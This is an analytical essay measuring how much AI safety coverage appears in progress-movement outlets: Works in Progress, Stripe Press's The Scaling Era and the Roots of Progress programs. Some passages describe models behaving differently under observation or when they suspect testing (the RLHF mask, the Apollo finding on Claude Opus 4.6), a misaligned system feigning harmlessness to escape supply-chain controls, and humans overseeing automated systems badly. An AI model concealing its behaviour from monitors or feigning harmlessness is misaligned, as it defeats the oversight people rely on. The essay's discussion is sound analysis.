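Mousa's article begins with CheXNet, a 2017 AI model that might have been expected to put radiologists out of work. It detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 images, and it can classify a new scan in under a second on a consumer chip. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that "people should stop training radiologists now".

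In 2025, American training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Mousa, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy and later joined the 2026 Roots of Progress fellowship, reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that decade, so the real increase is much smaller if the figure ignores inflation.

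Part of Mousa's explanation is that the models do worse in hospitals than in tests. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most models do one task on one kind of image, such as checking a chest scan for a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens for an ordinary day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. Yet among the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent had been tested at only one.

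Good test results can be misleading, as they were in breast cancer screening. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms more accurately with early computer aids. The American government approved the aids and began paying radiologists an extra $7 for each scan they read with one, and by 2010 they were using them on about 74 percent of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer.

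Doctors may have been trusting the software too much. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a different group reading the same films without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. The two groups were small and may have differed in skill, and the software was primitive compared with CheXNet. But a more accurate model won't necessarily solve the problem, because people have more reason to stop checking software that is usually right.

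Removing the doctor would solve that problem, but the law and insurers are obstacles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asks makers of assistive software to show that it performs as well as products already on sale. Makers of software that works without a doctor must also prove that it will reject images it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which screens diabetics for eye disease, is one of the few products to have met these requirements. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis, and it needs two photographs of the eye that are sharp enough. Otherwise, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

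Malpractice insurers worry that one software fault could injure many patients at once. Some contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR gets around these limits by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics follow the instructions exactly.

Mousa's remaining explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images. They also supervised scans, taught, and talked to other doctors. Cheaper reading may also lead doctors to order more scans, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something once it takes fewer resources. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27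 percent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 percent on CT scans, and none lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient grew by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

This argument depends on the 36 percent figure. If software did all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, each scan would take 64 percent of the radiologist time it takes now. The number of scans would have to rise by 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56) to keep the same number of radiologists busy. The growth between 2000 and 2008 was slightly more than that, so an increase that large could happen.

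One reader of the Understanding AI reprint objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read images. If AI took over the reading, a radiologist who spends 90 percent of the day on it would need ten times as many scans to fill the same hours. The same reader thought regulation and payment rules explained far more than the Jevons paradox did, and the calculation supports that view, at least for radiologists who mostly read. The reader also thought software developers, who have no such protection, should expect a different future.

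Mousa limits her conclusion to the first years after a technology appears and says that a sharp rise in AI capabilities could change it. She points out that machines already make 94 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. The Waymo taxis the magazine mentioned in 2026 are a more serious exception to her conclusion, because driving, like radiology, is a dangerous job in which legal responsibility matters. A taxi company that controls both the car and the software can accept the liability, much as the maker of IDx-DR does. This suggests that the legal and insurance barriers Mousa describes can fall fairly quickly once a company trusts its system enough to pay for its mistakes.

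### Danger and delay

Krier and Mousa differ over how much to infer from an impressive test result. Krier sees AI victories at Go and poker as reasons to think that powerful AI is coming and that safety research should hurry, while Mousa treats a good score as weak evidence of what will happen in a hospital. Slow adoption in hospitals gives little protection against a dangerous model that someone can use without a hospital's permission, so it would be a mistake to conclude from Mousa's article alone that there is plenty of time.

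Both writers nonetheless discuss systems that meet conditions their training didn't include. Krier's agent can still collect keys in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, while Mousa's radiology models have the right goal but become worse at it. A system that competently does the wrong thing is more dangerous, because incompetence like that of the radiology models is easier to notice and mostly leads to delay.

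Mousa's article is also more useful to people who worry about AI safety than its category suggests. Many plans for controlling AI depend on a person checking what the system does, and the mammogram studies in her article are evidence that people check badly. Her account of insurers is also relevant. In Crawford's history, insurers pay for product testing because fires cost them money, but in radiology they have mostly refused to cover the risk. Refusing also prevents harm, but it doesn't produce a tested product. An editor who wanted the magazine to cover AI safety without discussing extinction could learn a lot from this article.

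One disadvantage of Krier's article as a model for future coverage is that an introduction to a fast-moving field is out of date within a year or two, while the story of the mammogram software will still be true in 2040. Staying accurate matters to a magazine that sells a print edition and whose most popular articles include one on the history of mathematics.

### Neglect or a taste for the underrated

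In November 2026 the magazine's list of interests still did not mention AI. None of the 28 suggestions in *More articles we would like to commission*, a list that was online by May 2026, is about AI either. The suggested topics include tipping, super glue and Polish fracking. One is about how gas turbines became so efficient, but it does not mention the data centers they can power. Although the list is only a sample of what the editors want, the absence of AI in 2026 is unlikely to be an accident.

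The editors must be aware of the subject. Saloni Dattani, a founding editor, advises Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Rob Wiblin, who has interviewed many AI safety researchers for the 80,000 Hours podcast, co-wrote an article in Issue 25, though it is about why people should bury their trash.

Wiblin's article suggests a more charitable explanation. Works in Progress describes itself as a magazine of "new and underrated ideas", and by 2026 few people thought AI was underrated. *All Work and No Play* (2026), Asterisk's issue on AI and jobs, opens by remarking that any literate person has almost certainly heard that AI will take their job. Krier's article fits this explanation well, since he wrote it when governments still gave AI safety little attention. Mousa's also fits, since it showed that the opposite of a famous prediction had happened.

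The magazine's preferred kinds of article are also a poor fit for AI safety. Its editors call the historical case study their staple, and AI safety has a short history. *Write for Notes in Progress*, a request for shorter pieces, asks for concrete claims over abstract ones and real examples over hypotheticals. An essay about how a superintelligent system might one day behave would meet neither request. Krier meets them by writing about boats and keys, and Mousa by writing about clinics.

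This explanation is better than plain neglect, but it is incomplete. The magazine often writes about housing, nuclear power and birth rates, which many others also cover, because its editors think those subjects matter and that they have something to add. They could make the same case for AI safety. The commissioning list asks for an article on the American government's "disease detectives", who have investigated outbreaks since 1951. The people who test AI models for dangerous abilities do similar work, and an article on their methods would be concrete and fairly new to most readers.

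The magazine's record also goes against Crawford's prediction of growing attention to safety. Its one known safety-centred article dates from 2022. A single article is too little to establish a decline, and the editors may have decided they had nothing more to say. But readers who discovered the magazine in 2026 would have learned much about how people improved electricity, medicine and railways, and almost nothing about whether anyone is doing the same for AI.

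## AI in the books of Stripe Press

Stripe Press has published one book mainly about AI, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*. This was the only one of the 21 titles listed on the publisher's website in November 2026 with AI in its name. The book has a chapter on safety, and its speakers disagree about whether people will be able to control the systems AI companies are building. The main objection to the book is about its choice of speakers.

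### From podcast to book

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, consists mostly of excerpts from Patel's podcast. Patel started the podcast in 2020, while he was a student in Texas, and called it The Lunar Society after a club of eighteenth-century industrialists and natural philosophers in Birmingham. According to *Between Hype and History*, a review essay in *American Affairs*, his first guests were economists from Cowen's university, and he made episodes about progress studies. He concentrated on AI only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

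The title refers to the discovery that AI models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in the book that training AGI would take 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest models then took about 10²⁵, so developers would need 10,000 to 100,000 times more computing. Kaplan thinks they will manage it by 2030. He also gives a 10 to 30 percent chance that he is "just kind of nuts", as quoted in Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*.

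About twenty people speak in the book. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Cowen also appears, as do two people from AI safety funding: Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, who advised it.

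Patel and Leech cut up the interviews and regrouped the excerpts by subject. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode for the book's launch, Patel describes Amodei explaining why scaling works and, on the next page, Hassabis setting out DeepMind's plans. Each chapter has an introduction followed by around a dozen excerpts, with technical terms defined in the margins. Biographies of the speakers appear only in an appendix. This keeps attention on the ideas, but a reader who skips the appendix may not realize which speakers run AI companies and which have spent their careers warning about them.

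Arena lists the eight chapters, in order, as scaling, evaluations, internals, safety, inputs, impact, explosion and timelines.

Stripe Press has given AI misalignment less prominence in its advertising for Patel's *The Scaling Era*. In an early trade listing, under the title *Oral History of the Scaling Era* (Patel, 2025), the publisher asked whether people will be able to make AI systems share their goals, and what happens if they can't. In the current description, it asks instead what the world will look like with billions of AIs as smart as humans or smarter. The short version on the publisher's own page doesn't mention misalignment or Yudkowsky, but it also leaves out Zuckerberg, so the cuts may only have been for length. The longer description in Apple's bookstore still advertises discussions of misalignment and AI takeover.

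### What the speakers say about safety

One of the book's eight chapters is about safety, but two others also relate to it. The chapter on internals covers how models work inside, which researchers study partly to find out whether a model is lying. The "explosion" in the seventh chapter is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happened quickly, people would have little time to find and correct mistakes.

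The basic problem of alignment, according to Arena's review, is that developers can't simply edit a language model's goals. The model is in effect an enormous table of numbers, and they don't know which numbers make it give a particular answer. Instead, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A popular joke among AI researchers shows the model as a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft and RLHF as its smiley-face mask. The joke reflects a worry that training may change how a model behaves in front of people without changing what it would do in other circumstances.

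Patel and his guests also discuss how a misaligned system might take over. He asks Shulman whether people could stop rogue AIs by controlling the supply chains they would need at first. AI systems run on chips, and making advanced chips takes machines and materials from many countries, so a government could in principle cut off one of the suppliers. But it would have to notice the danger in time and persuade other governments to help, and a capable system would have a strong reason to appear harmless until it no longer needed those suppliers.

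The speakers disagree most sharply about how fast AI will change the world. According to Patel's summary on the podcast, Shulman thinks an intelligence explosion could produce about a thousand years of intellectual and social progress in a month. Cowen doubts that even economic growth will be explosive, and argues in the book that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would absorb most of the gains from cheap intelligence. This disagreement matters for safety because governments can deal with many dangers as they appear if Cowen is right, as they did with cars and X-rays, whereas at the speed Shulman describes, a law that takes a year to pass would come long after the events it was meant to govern.

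Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team that invented RLHF, holds a position between these. Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* shows how much material on safety Patel had collected before he made the book. Going by its timestamps, about 100 of its 187 minutes cover AI takeover, whether alignment research also speeds up dangerous AI, companies' safety policies and Christiano's own research.

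Patel first asks Christiano to describe concretely a good world after AGI. Christiano imagines AI systems running companies and even fighting wars on behalf of humans, who mostly live off their investments. He admits that he can think of better worlds, but in this one people could adopt the technology without also having to decide, within a few years, whether AI systems should eventually replace them. He thinks humanity would need many generations to make that decision well. He says developers shouldn't build AI if the only kind they can build forces the decision on everyone.

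For the period in between, he also proposes that the law limit access to the physical means or the dangerous advice where destruction is easier than defense. The law barely needs to forbid private tank factories today because hardly anyone could afford one, but it would need to in a much richer world. A ban on asking an AI system how to kill a million people is easy to write, but a ban on using one to manipulate voters is not, because ordinary persuasion looks much the same. Christiano expects that governments would eventually need international agreements, and that this system would at some point fail to contain new dangers, though it might last a long time.

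Patel presses Christiano on whether such close control of AI systems could be wrong. He suggests that if a model ever became something like a person, reading and rewriting its mind would be worse than totalitarian. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that mistreating AI systems will one day matter a great deal, and he would not dismiss the possibility even for GPT-4. He says alignment research would help here too, because developers need to know whether they have built a system that hates its situation. If they have, he says, a technology company with a quarterly business plan is the wrong kind of organization to be building it.

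### Who is missing

American Affairs notes that neither Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, nor Gary Marcus appears in the book. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, and Marcus has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, is the main speaker who doubts that current models are truly intelligent. After the book was finished, Patel interviewed Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, who are both more cautious about what scaling alone can achieve.

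These gaps do not make AI look safer. Without LeCun's case, both the cures and the disasters seem close, while a reader who had heard it might conclude that both are far away. The people Patel chose probably take the risk of disaster more seriously than the average AI researcher does, so the guest list gives little support to the suspicion that a progress publisher is hiding the danger.

The book's lack of policy matters more. The reviewer in *American Affairs* complains that it offers policymakers little and never discusses export controls on chips or whether federal law should override state laws on AI. The complaint is unsurprising, since the reviewer works in technology policy and the same essay appears on the website of a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, as *Between Hype and History* (2026). But Patel had relevant material. Christiano had talked to him about legal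 limits and treaties, and Yudkowsky about a moratorium on AI development. Patel had objected to Yudkowsky that stopping systems before they were dangerous might look like crying wolf. A chapter on what governments should do could have set that argument beside Christiano's proposal and the case for leaving the companies alone.

### An oral history of the elite

Oral historians usually record people whom official records ignore, such as steelworkers and coal miners. A review in American Affairs points out that Patel instead recorded some of the most powerful people in the technology industry. The reviewer admires the book and values hearing what these people think, but describes it as "a community talking to itself" and warns that it presents a worldview rather than a survey of the field.

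Interviewing insiders is useful because they know things that outsiders don't, and some of what they say goes against their interests. When Patel asks Amodei why scaling works, Amodei answers that "we still don't know". A chief executive raising billions of dollars on the strength of scaling has no obvious motive to invent that admission, so it is more believable than a promise.

Warnings are harder to judge, because the claim that a product may soon outthink humanity also works as advertising. One Goodreads reviewer of Patel's *The Scaling Era* calls the interviews subtle marketing by people with a stake in language models, and another complains about hype and far-fetched takeover scenarios in the same sentence. This suspicion is reasonable when the warnings come from heads of companies, but it makes little sense for Yudkowsky, who sells no models and wants the companies to stop building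 them.

American Affairs gives the speakers' disagreements as another reason to trust them, since mere hype would be more uniform. Some speakers think current safety methods are adequate, and others think the companies are building something they can't reliably control. That disagreement is real, but people who disagree can still share assumptions. In the book's last chapter, the speakers who predict when AGI will arrive all give dates between 2025 and 2040. A reader comparing those dates could easily forget that other experts reject the whole range. According to a footnote in the same chapter, each speaker defines AGI differently, so even comparing their dates is doubtful.

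Patel's own position is complicated. He has never worked for an AI company, and he says he often turns down influential people who ask to come on the podcast, because he would have to spend a week or two reading their work. But the two friends who questioned him at the launch, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, were researchers at Anthropic and also speak in the book. He told them that the podcast's output comes from them and a couple of other people who feed him ideas. He may have been exaggerating out of politeness. Still, friends can influence which questions seem interesting without paying anyone, and American Affairs observes that Patel rarely raises public controversies with his guests and that they trust him partly for this reason. (Stripe, for its part, sponsored at least one episode of the podcast, as Metacast's *Gwern Branwen* records.)

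In *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, an interview with the reading group Pathways to Progress, Leech says one purpose of the book is to suggest that people should largely take AI companies at their word. He also says that nobody should defer to the heads of those companies, who have strong incentives and have been wrong before. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the companies' aims and the second about their results. Leech wants readers to believe that the companies are trying to build systems that improve themselves, since they say so openly and spend accordingly. To judge whether a system can do what a company claims, he recommends asking whether software can check the answer automatically, as it can for a mathematical proof but not for a great poem.

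That is good advice for judging claims about capability, but it doesn't work well for safety. No program can check whether a model would behave well in a situation that has never occurred, so readers have to rely on argument and on their opinion of the speaker. The format may favor the builders here. One Goodreads reviewer, who had been skeptical of language models before reading the book, found the people who train and test models more credible than those whose work was more speculative. Arguments about future systems are always speculative, though, and an engineer who knows how to train today's models doesn't necessarily know whether people will be able to control much more capable ones.

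The book informs readers well about what the builders expect and fear, but much less about what anyone outside the companies could do. The choice of speakers matters most here, because a reader who hears mainly about technical methods and company decisions is likely to conclude that safety is the companies' business. Crawford, who thinks safety is mostly a job for technologists and founders, might not object to that conclusion. The book does reach founders. According to KQ2, it was the tenth most popular title in a 2026 ranking of business books that startups bought.

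The book's other limitation is its age. The interviews stop in November 2024, so even the newest was two years old by late 2026. One Goodreads reviewer complained in October 2025 that the book left out the boom in AI agents. Leech himself doubts that it is sane to write a printed book about AI, and calls the words "oral history" in the title a "protective amulet". The arguments about takeover and speed should last longer than the predictions because they depend less on which models exist.

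### The other twenty books

*The Scaling Era* is best classified as risk-adjacent. It has a chapter on safety and covers the dangers of AI in parts of several others, which is too much for it to fit under AI use or industry. But its explanations of how language models work and what they might do to the economy don't depend on AI being dangerous.

| Category | Stripe Press titles |
|---|---|
| Safety-centred | None |
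| Risk-adjacent | *The Scaling Era* |
| AI use or industry | None |
| Not mainly about AI | The other 20 |

AI is thus the main subject of about 5 percent of the list, and none of the books is mainly about AI safety. AI's share looks larger among recent books. *Stripe Press*, a catalog from the bookseller Books N Things Warehouse, gives dates for 19 of the titles, and *The Scaling Era* is one of six that came out after ChatGPT. The publisher has also built the book its own website, which few of its other titles have.

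Seven of the remaining books are about running companies, building communities or investing, and most of the others are about the history of technology or the causes of progress. Stewart Brand's *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One*, published in January 2026, argues that looking after things is essential to civilization. Brian Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* examines how producers learned to make goods from penicillin to semiconductors more cheaply.

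Two older books treat the subject as history. M. Mitchell Waldrop's *The Dream Machine* is about the man who started the work that led to the internet. Richard Hamming's *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* includes three chapters on AI, but they date from the 1990s and are mainly about what computers can do and whether machines can think.

Hobart and Huber's *Boom* (2024) contrasts most sharply with *The Scaling Era*. It argues that the forces behind financial bubbles also produce great technological advances, with examples including the Manhattan Project, the Moon landings and Bitcoin. AI is prominent in the book's endorsements. Cowen writes that bubbles helped build the railroads and the internet and will probably do the same for AI. According to Marc Andreessen, the book shows that humanity's greatest risk is too little progress, rather than climate change or misaligned superintelligent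 AI. Andreessen may overstate what Hobart and Huber meant, but the publisher chose to use his endorsement to sell the book.

Leech also expects some good to come from a bubble. He compares AI investment to the dot-com boom, when companies went bankrupt after laying far too much optical fiber, which other firms later bought cheaply. In February 2026 he gave an AI bubble about a 15 percent chance of bursting within 18 months, and thought a crash might delay progress by five or six years. Anyone who agrees with Andreessen would consider that delay a serious loss, but Yudkowsky would presumably welcome it because researchers would have several more years to work on alignment.

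## Roots of Progress: newsletter, conference and writing fellowship

The Roots of Progress Institute runs a newsletter, a conference and a writing fellowship, and AI is a major topic in all three. They included little about AI safety in 2024 and 2025, but more in 2026, when the institute put it on the conference program and among the subjects it wanted fellows to write about.

### The link digests

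Jason Crawford sends newsletter subscribers long digests of job advertisements, product launches, new essays and quotations from social media, with his own comments. He published ten between January 2025 and February 2026, pausing from June to mid-December 2025 while he finished his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. Most of the commentary normally goes only to paying subscribers, but he made the whole February 2026 digest free.

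The table below counts the items in the free text that are mainly about AI. Several comments on the same piece of news count as one item. "Capability" covers new models, agents and test scores, and "risk" covers items mainly about AI safety.

| Digests | Capability | Use or industry | Policy and other | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from 2025 | 12 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 63 |
| January 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
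| February 2026 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| Total | 17 | 49 | 16 | 17 | 99 |

About one item in six is about risk, and about half are about use or industry. Another reader would classify a handful of items differently, but that probably wouldn't change the proportions much.

The share of AI items about risk rose in 2026. Some of the rise comes from the February digest, the only one that includes the commentary usually reserved for paying subscribers. Without that commentary, 5 of the 17 AI items in the two 2026 digests are about risk, or 29 percent, compared with 11 percent in 2025. These are small numbers, and two of the five items are job advertisements that OpenAI and Anthropic happened to post that winter. Still, the increase is consistent with Crawford's view that safety is part of progress.

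Across the free text, nine of the 12 risk items advertise a job, grant, training program or donation appeal. For example, Crawford told readers that the British government's AI Security Institute was hiring researchers and that Open Philanthropy wanted proposals for technical safety research. The other three announce a paper on how states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence, the scenario forecast AI 2027, and Softmax, a company working on a theory of alignment. Free subscribers would therefore find few arguments about AI safety.

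The February 2026 digest does contain good arguments. One item concerns Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Good behavior from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

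In another item, Crawford discusses an Anthropic paper on whether AI failures will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like industrial accidents, in which a muddled system does something that neither it nor anyone else intended. The paper suggests that accidents deserve more attention. Crawford agrees that people have underrated them, but he doubts that the result will hold as AI improves, because developers are quickly making their systems more coherent and a coherent system is better at pursuing a wrong goal. He concludes that the classic misalignment scenario is no less worrying than before.

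Crawford also quotes at length from Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI and writes that "We are not prepared." Painter says models now score so well on question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge that the tests can no longer rule anything out. The alternatives are quick surveys of researchers, which are vague, and controlled trials, which are slow and expensive. The next item is a list of defenses, from cybersecurity to wastewater monitoring, by Séb Krier, who wrote the Works in Progress introduction to AI safety. After that, the policy writer Dean Ball complains about a New York bill that would make real estate brokers who use AI file an annual impact assessment. Crawford includes both the danger of AI and the burden of clumsy rules, roughly as he recommends in his essays.

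But the headings in other digests suggest that February was unusual. The subscribers' part of the January 2026 digest had 22 headings, including seven about AI, such as "AI writes a browser" and "AI could do even more things". None of them mentioned safety. The series then paused again. The Roots of Progress published 12 posts between April and early September 2026, but none was a link digest. Most announced the institute's programs and jobs. In one of the few essays, Crawford explained that he uses AI a lot when he writes, though not for drafting.

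### Three conferences

At the first Progress Conference, in October 2024, Cowen explained to Dwarkesh Patel why he doubts that AI will cause explosive growth. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026*, a page that promotes the event partly with past reviews, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the attendees. He had expected natural accelerationists, and he joked that their slogan would promise that if AI threatens humanity within ten years, hard work can reduce that to five. Most of the people he talked to were worried about safety and understood how AI might rapidly improve itself, but most supported AI anyway, "out of some generic loyalty to Progress".

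Alexander acknowledged that he may have talked to an unrepresentative group, and people who worry about AI are surely more likely to seek him out. If he is right, though, the movement's publications understate how much its members worry. That would fit Zvi Mowshowitz's theory that some people in the movement praise progress in public but keep their fears private. Another possible explanation is that people who know a lot about housing or nuclear power worry about AI but don't feel qualified to write about it.

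AI was much more prominent at the 2025 conference. Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, was also a keynote speaker. One of the four tracks was called "AI Protopia" (a protopia is a future that keeps getting a little better). The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025* describes the track's theme as how AI can improve the world "and how to not mess up beneficial AI deployment". The track covered faster science, free speech, government inertia, and how quickly AI would change things.

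In that description, the main risk is failing to deploy AI well, and misalignment does not appear. Of the 62 speakers listed on the page, only Emmett Shear, who led the company Softmax, ran an organization whose stated purpose was alignment. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also spoke, but in the session on culture. None of the nine keynote speakers was mainly known for work on AI safety.

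A keynote by the head of an AI company does not by itself amount to abundance framing, since an interviewer can ask him about anything. But Corin Wagen, an attendee who runs a scientific software company, was surprised by how optimistic the typical attendee was about AI for science. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira, who also attended, described a "fierce and generalized techno-optimism" that went well beyond what he knew from Democratic circles. Neither account contradicts Alexander, because a person can expect AI to cure diseases and also fear it.

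In 2026 the institute split AI between two conference tracks. The track on AI and robotics covered AI in the physical world, with talks on self-driving cars, drone delivery, humanoid robots and robots that make medicine. The "Security & Resilience" track included AI safety, along with pandemic preparedness, cryptography and supply chains. This was the first of the two later conferences to name AI safety in a track description.

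Putting AI safety outside the AI track has some merit. Crawford thinks safety comes from combining many small solutions, and a talk on AI safety next to one on biosecurity could show people in both fields that they face some of the same attackers. But someone who went to the AI track to hear about robots could spend two days on AI without hearing about AI safety. A session on how a humanoid robot might misread its instructions would have fit in both tracks.

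The 27 speakers the institute had announced when it opened applications included no head of a company that builds large language models. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind came closest. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, was a keynote speaker, as was Cowen. Several others could speak with authority about danger, among them Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics, and the journalist Kelsey Piper. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, has written some of the best-known American bills on AI safety, but he is also a hero of the campaign to build more housing, which would have been reason enough for a progress conference to want him.

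### How the fellowship works

The institute calls its fellowship the Blog-Building Intensive. It accepts people who know a subject and can already write, and trains them to write for the general public. The first round, in 2023, lasted about six weeks, and the second lasted eight. Since 2025, the program has lasted ten weeks. Fellows usually keep their jobs, since the program takes only 10 to 15 hours a week.

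Fellows write four essays, one every other week. The Roots of Progress Institute's *The 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* sets a target of around 1,000 words for three of them and 2,000 to 5,000 for the fourth, long enough to offer to a magazine. In the first week of each cycle, a fellow finds an idea, outlines it and writes a draft over the weekend. In the second week, other fellows and a professional editor, Mike Riggs, formerly of the magazine Reason, critique the draft, and the fellow publishes the essay on Friday. Fellows also have writing classes and talks by established authors, including Cowen.

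Fellows pay nothing. The institute covers their food and lodging at the conference and gives them a travel stipend. In 2026 it added a three-day retreat in Pennsylvania.

The institute chose its 43 fellows for 2026 from more than 400 applicants, or about one in ten. Besides writing samples, it looks for people who are "familiar with and aligned with" its ideas about human progress and agency. A writer who wants companies to make AI safer can easily meet that condition, but one who thinks they should stop building it would have to explain how that view fits the institute's ideas, and might not apply. The fellowship is therefore likely to attract safety writers whom Crawford already agrees with.

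Since 2024 the Roots of Progress Institute has reserved some fellowship places for people who write on chosen themes. AI was a theme only in 2024, alongside heavy industry. *The 2024 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* listed six groups of suggested topics, most of them about how AI works, what it would do for education, art or business, and what it means for copyright and jobs. In the group called "A rational approach to safety", the institute noted that others had written a lot about existential risk and less about smaller but real dangers, and asked what might concretely go wrong.

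The themes in 2025 were agriculture and health. The fellowship returned to AI in 2026, this time as a danger. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Announcing the 2026 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* named security and resilience as one theme and human talent as the other, and set aside 10 to 15 places for the two. It warned that more powerful AI brings "more potential for misalignment, surveillance, and epistemic breakdown" and listed AI safety among the backgrounds the institute hoped to see.

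In two years, the institute went from steering writers toward the smaller risks to naming misalignment first among the dangers of AI. This is a real change, but a limited one. The institute also says in the announcement that the question is how to defend against the risks of progress, not whether to pursue it, though some AI safety researchers consider the latter an open question. None of the ten speakers it named for fellows to learn from was a specialist in AI safety. Esvelt was included for biosecurity, and Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute for how people might flourish after AI.

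AI safety has never been a theme of its own.

### Counting the fellows

The Roots of Progress Institute's *Our Blog-Building Fellows* gives short biographies of all four cohorts. It says there are 43 fellows for 2026 but lists 41. The institute's *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026) says there are 42. It includes Sophie Kim, who is missing from the first list, but omits someone who is on it. The table covers the 42 people who appear on at least one of the lists and sorts them by what their biography presents as their main subject.

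| Cohort | Themes | Fellows | Safety-centred | Risk-adjacent | AI use or industry | Unclear | Not mainly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 2024 | AI; heavy industry | 24 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 2025 | Agriculture; health | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| 2026 | Security; human talent | 42 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 116 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 94 |

About one in five fellows works mainly on AI or a closely related subject, and about one in thirty focuses on AI safety. Safety-focused fellows make up 18 percent of the AI group, almost the same as the share of risk items in Crawford's digests.

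The themes influence who gets in. AI fellows made up a quarter of the cohort in 2024, a tenth in 2025 and more than a quarter in 2026. Yet the theme that mentioned AI safety brought in few people who write about it. In 2026, fellows who write about AI as a tool or a business outnumber those who write about AI safety three to one. For example, Patrick Mineault works on what neuroscience and AI can learn from each other, and Aaron Fried on AI for creative expression. Deena Mousa, whose article on radiologists appeared in Works in Progress, joined to write about AI's effects on poorer countries.

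Perhaps few safety writers applied. People who want to work on AI safety have their own programs, some of which pay a salary.

If Crawford's view is right, people working on safety should appear in most cohorts, and they appear in three out of four. This is only weak support, because a single person counts as an appearance. The critics predicted a few exceptions that defenders would mention often, and four people out of 116 fits that too.

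### The hard cases

Several of these decisions could have gone the other way, and with totals this small they matter.

Steven Adler, a fellow in the 2025 cohort, worked at OpenAI for four years, where he led the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. He now writes about avoiding AI catastrophes. Neither of the fellowship's themes that year was related to AI, so he won his place competing with the general applicants.

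According to Rosie Campbell's 2024 biography, AI could bring either flourishing or catastrophe, and she left engineering in 2017 to influence which it would be. The table classes her as safety-centred on that basis. She later worked with Robert Long, another 2024 fellow, on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would then owe them. The moral status of AI counts as risk-adjacent, so classifying by later work would leave the 2024 cohort with no safety-centred fellow. The table uses the biography because it is better evidence of what the institute thought it was supporting.

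Long's work is related to AI risk throughout, but his subject would still matter if every AI system were harmless, because a harmless system might suffer. The subject is arguably closer to safety than it looks, since developers need to know whether a system has wishes of its own before they try to control it, as Paul Christiano pointed out to Patel.

The same test helps classify the work of Dean Ball, who was in the 2024 cohort and writes about AI policy. Some of it is about private bodies that could set standards for AI companies, which counts as safety work if the standards are meant to prevent disasters. Much of the rest, such as his complaint about New York's real estate brokers, is about rules that he thinks would do harm even though nobody is in danger. Anton Leicht, from the 2025 cohort, describes his subject as the politics that arise "when fast progress meets slow institutions".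 In practice this means AI politics, which is explicitly included in the risk-adjacent category. If AI became safe, he would lose part of his subject but could still write about voters' anger over jobs.

Abi Olvera has the most unusual profile of the 2026 fellows. She spent a decade as an American diplomat, now researches AI risk, and also runs a network of 500 people in Washington who campaign for abundance. Although she works as a safety researcher, she counts as risk-adjacent because the fellowship supports writing, and her biography says she writes about how organized groups block housing and clinics.

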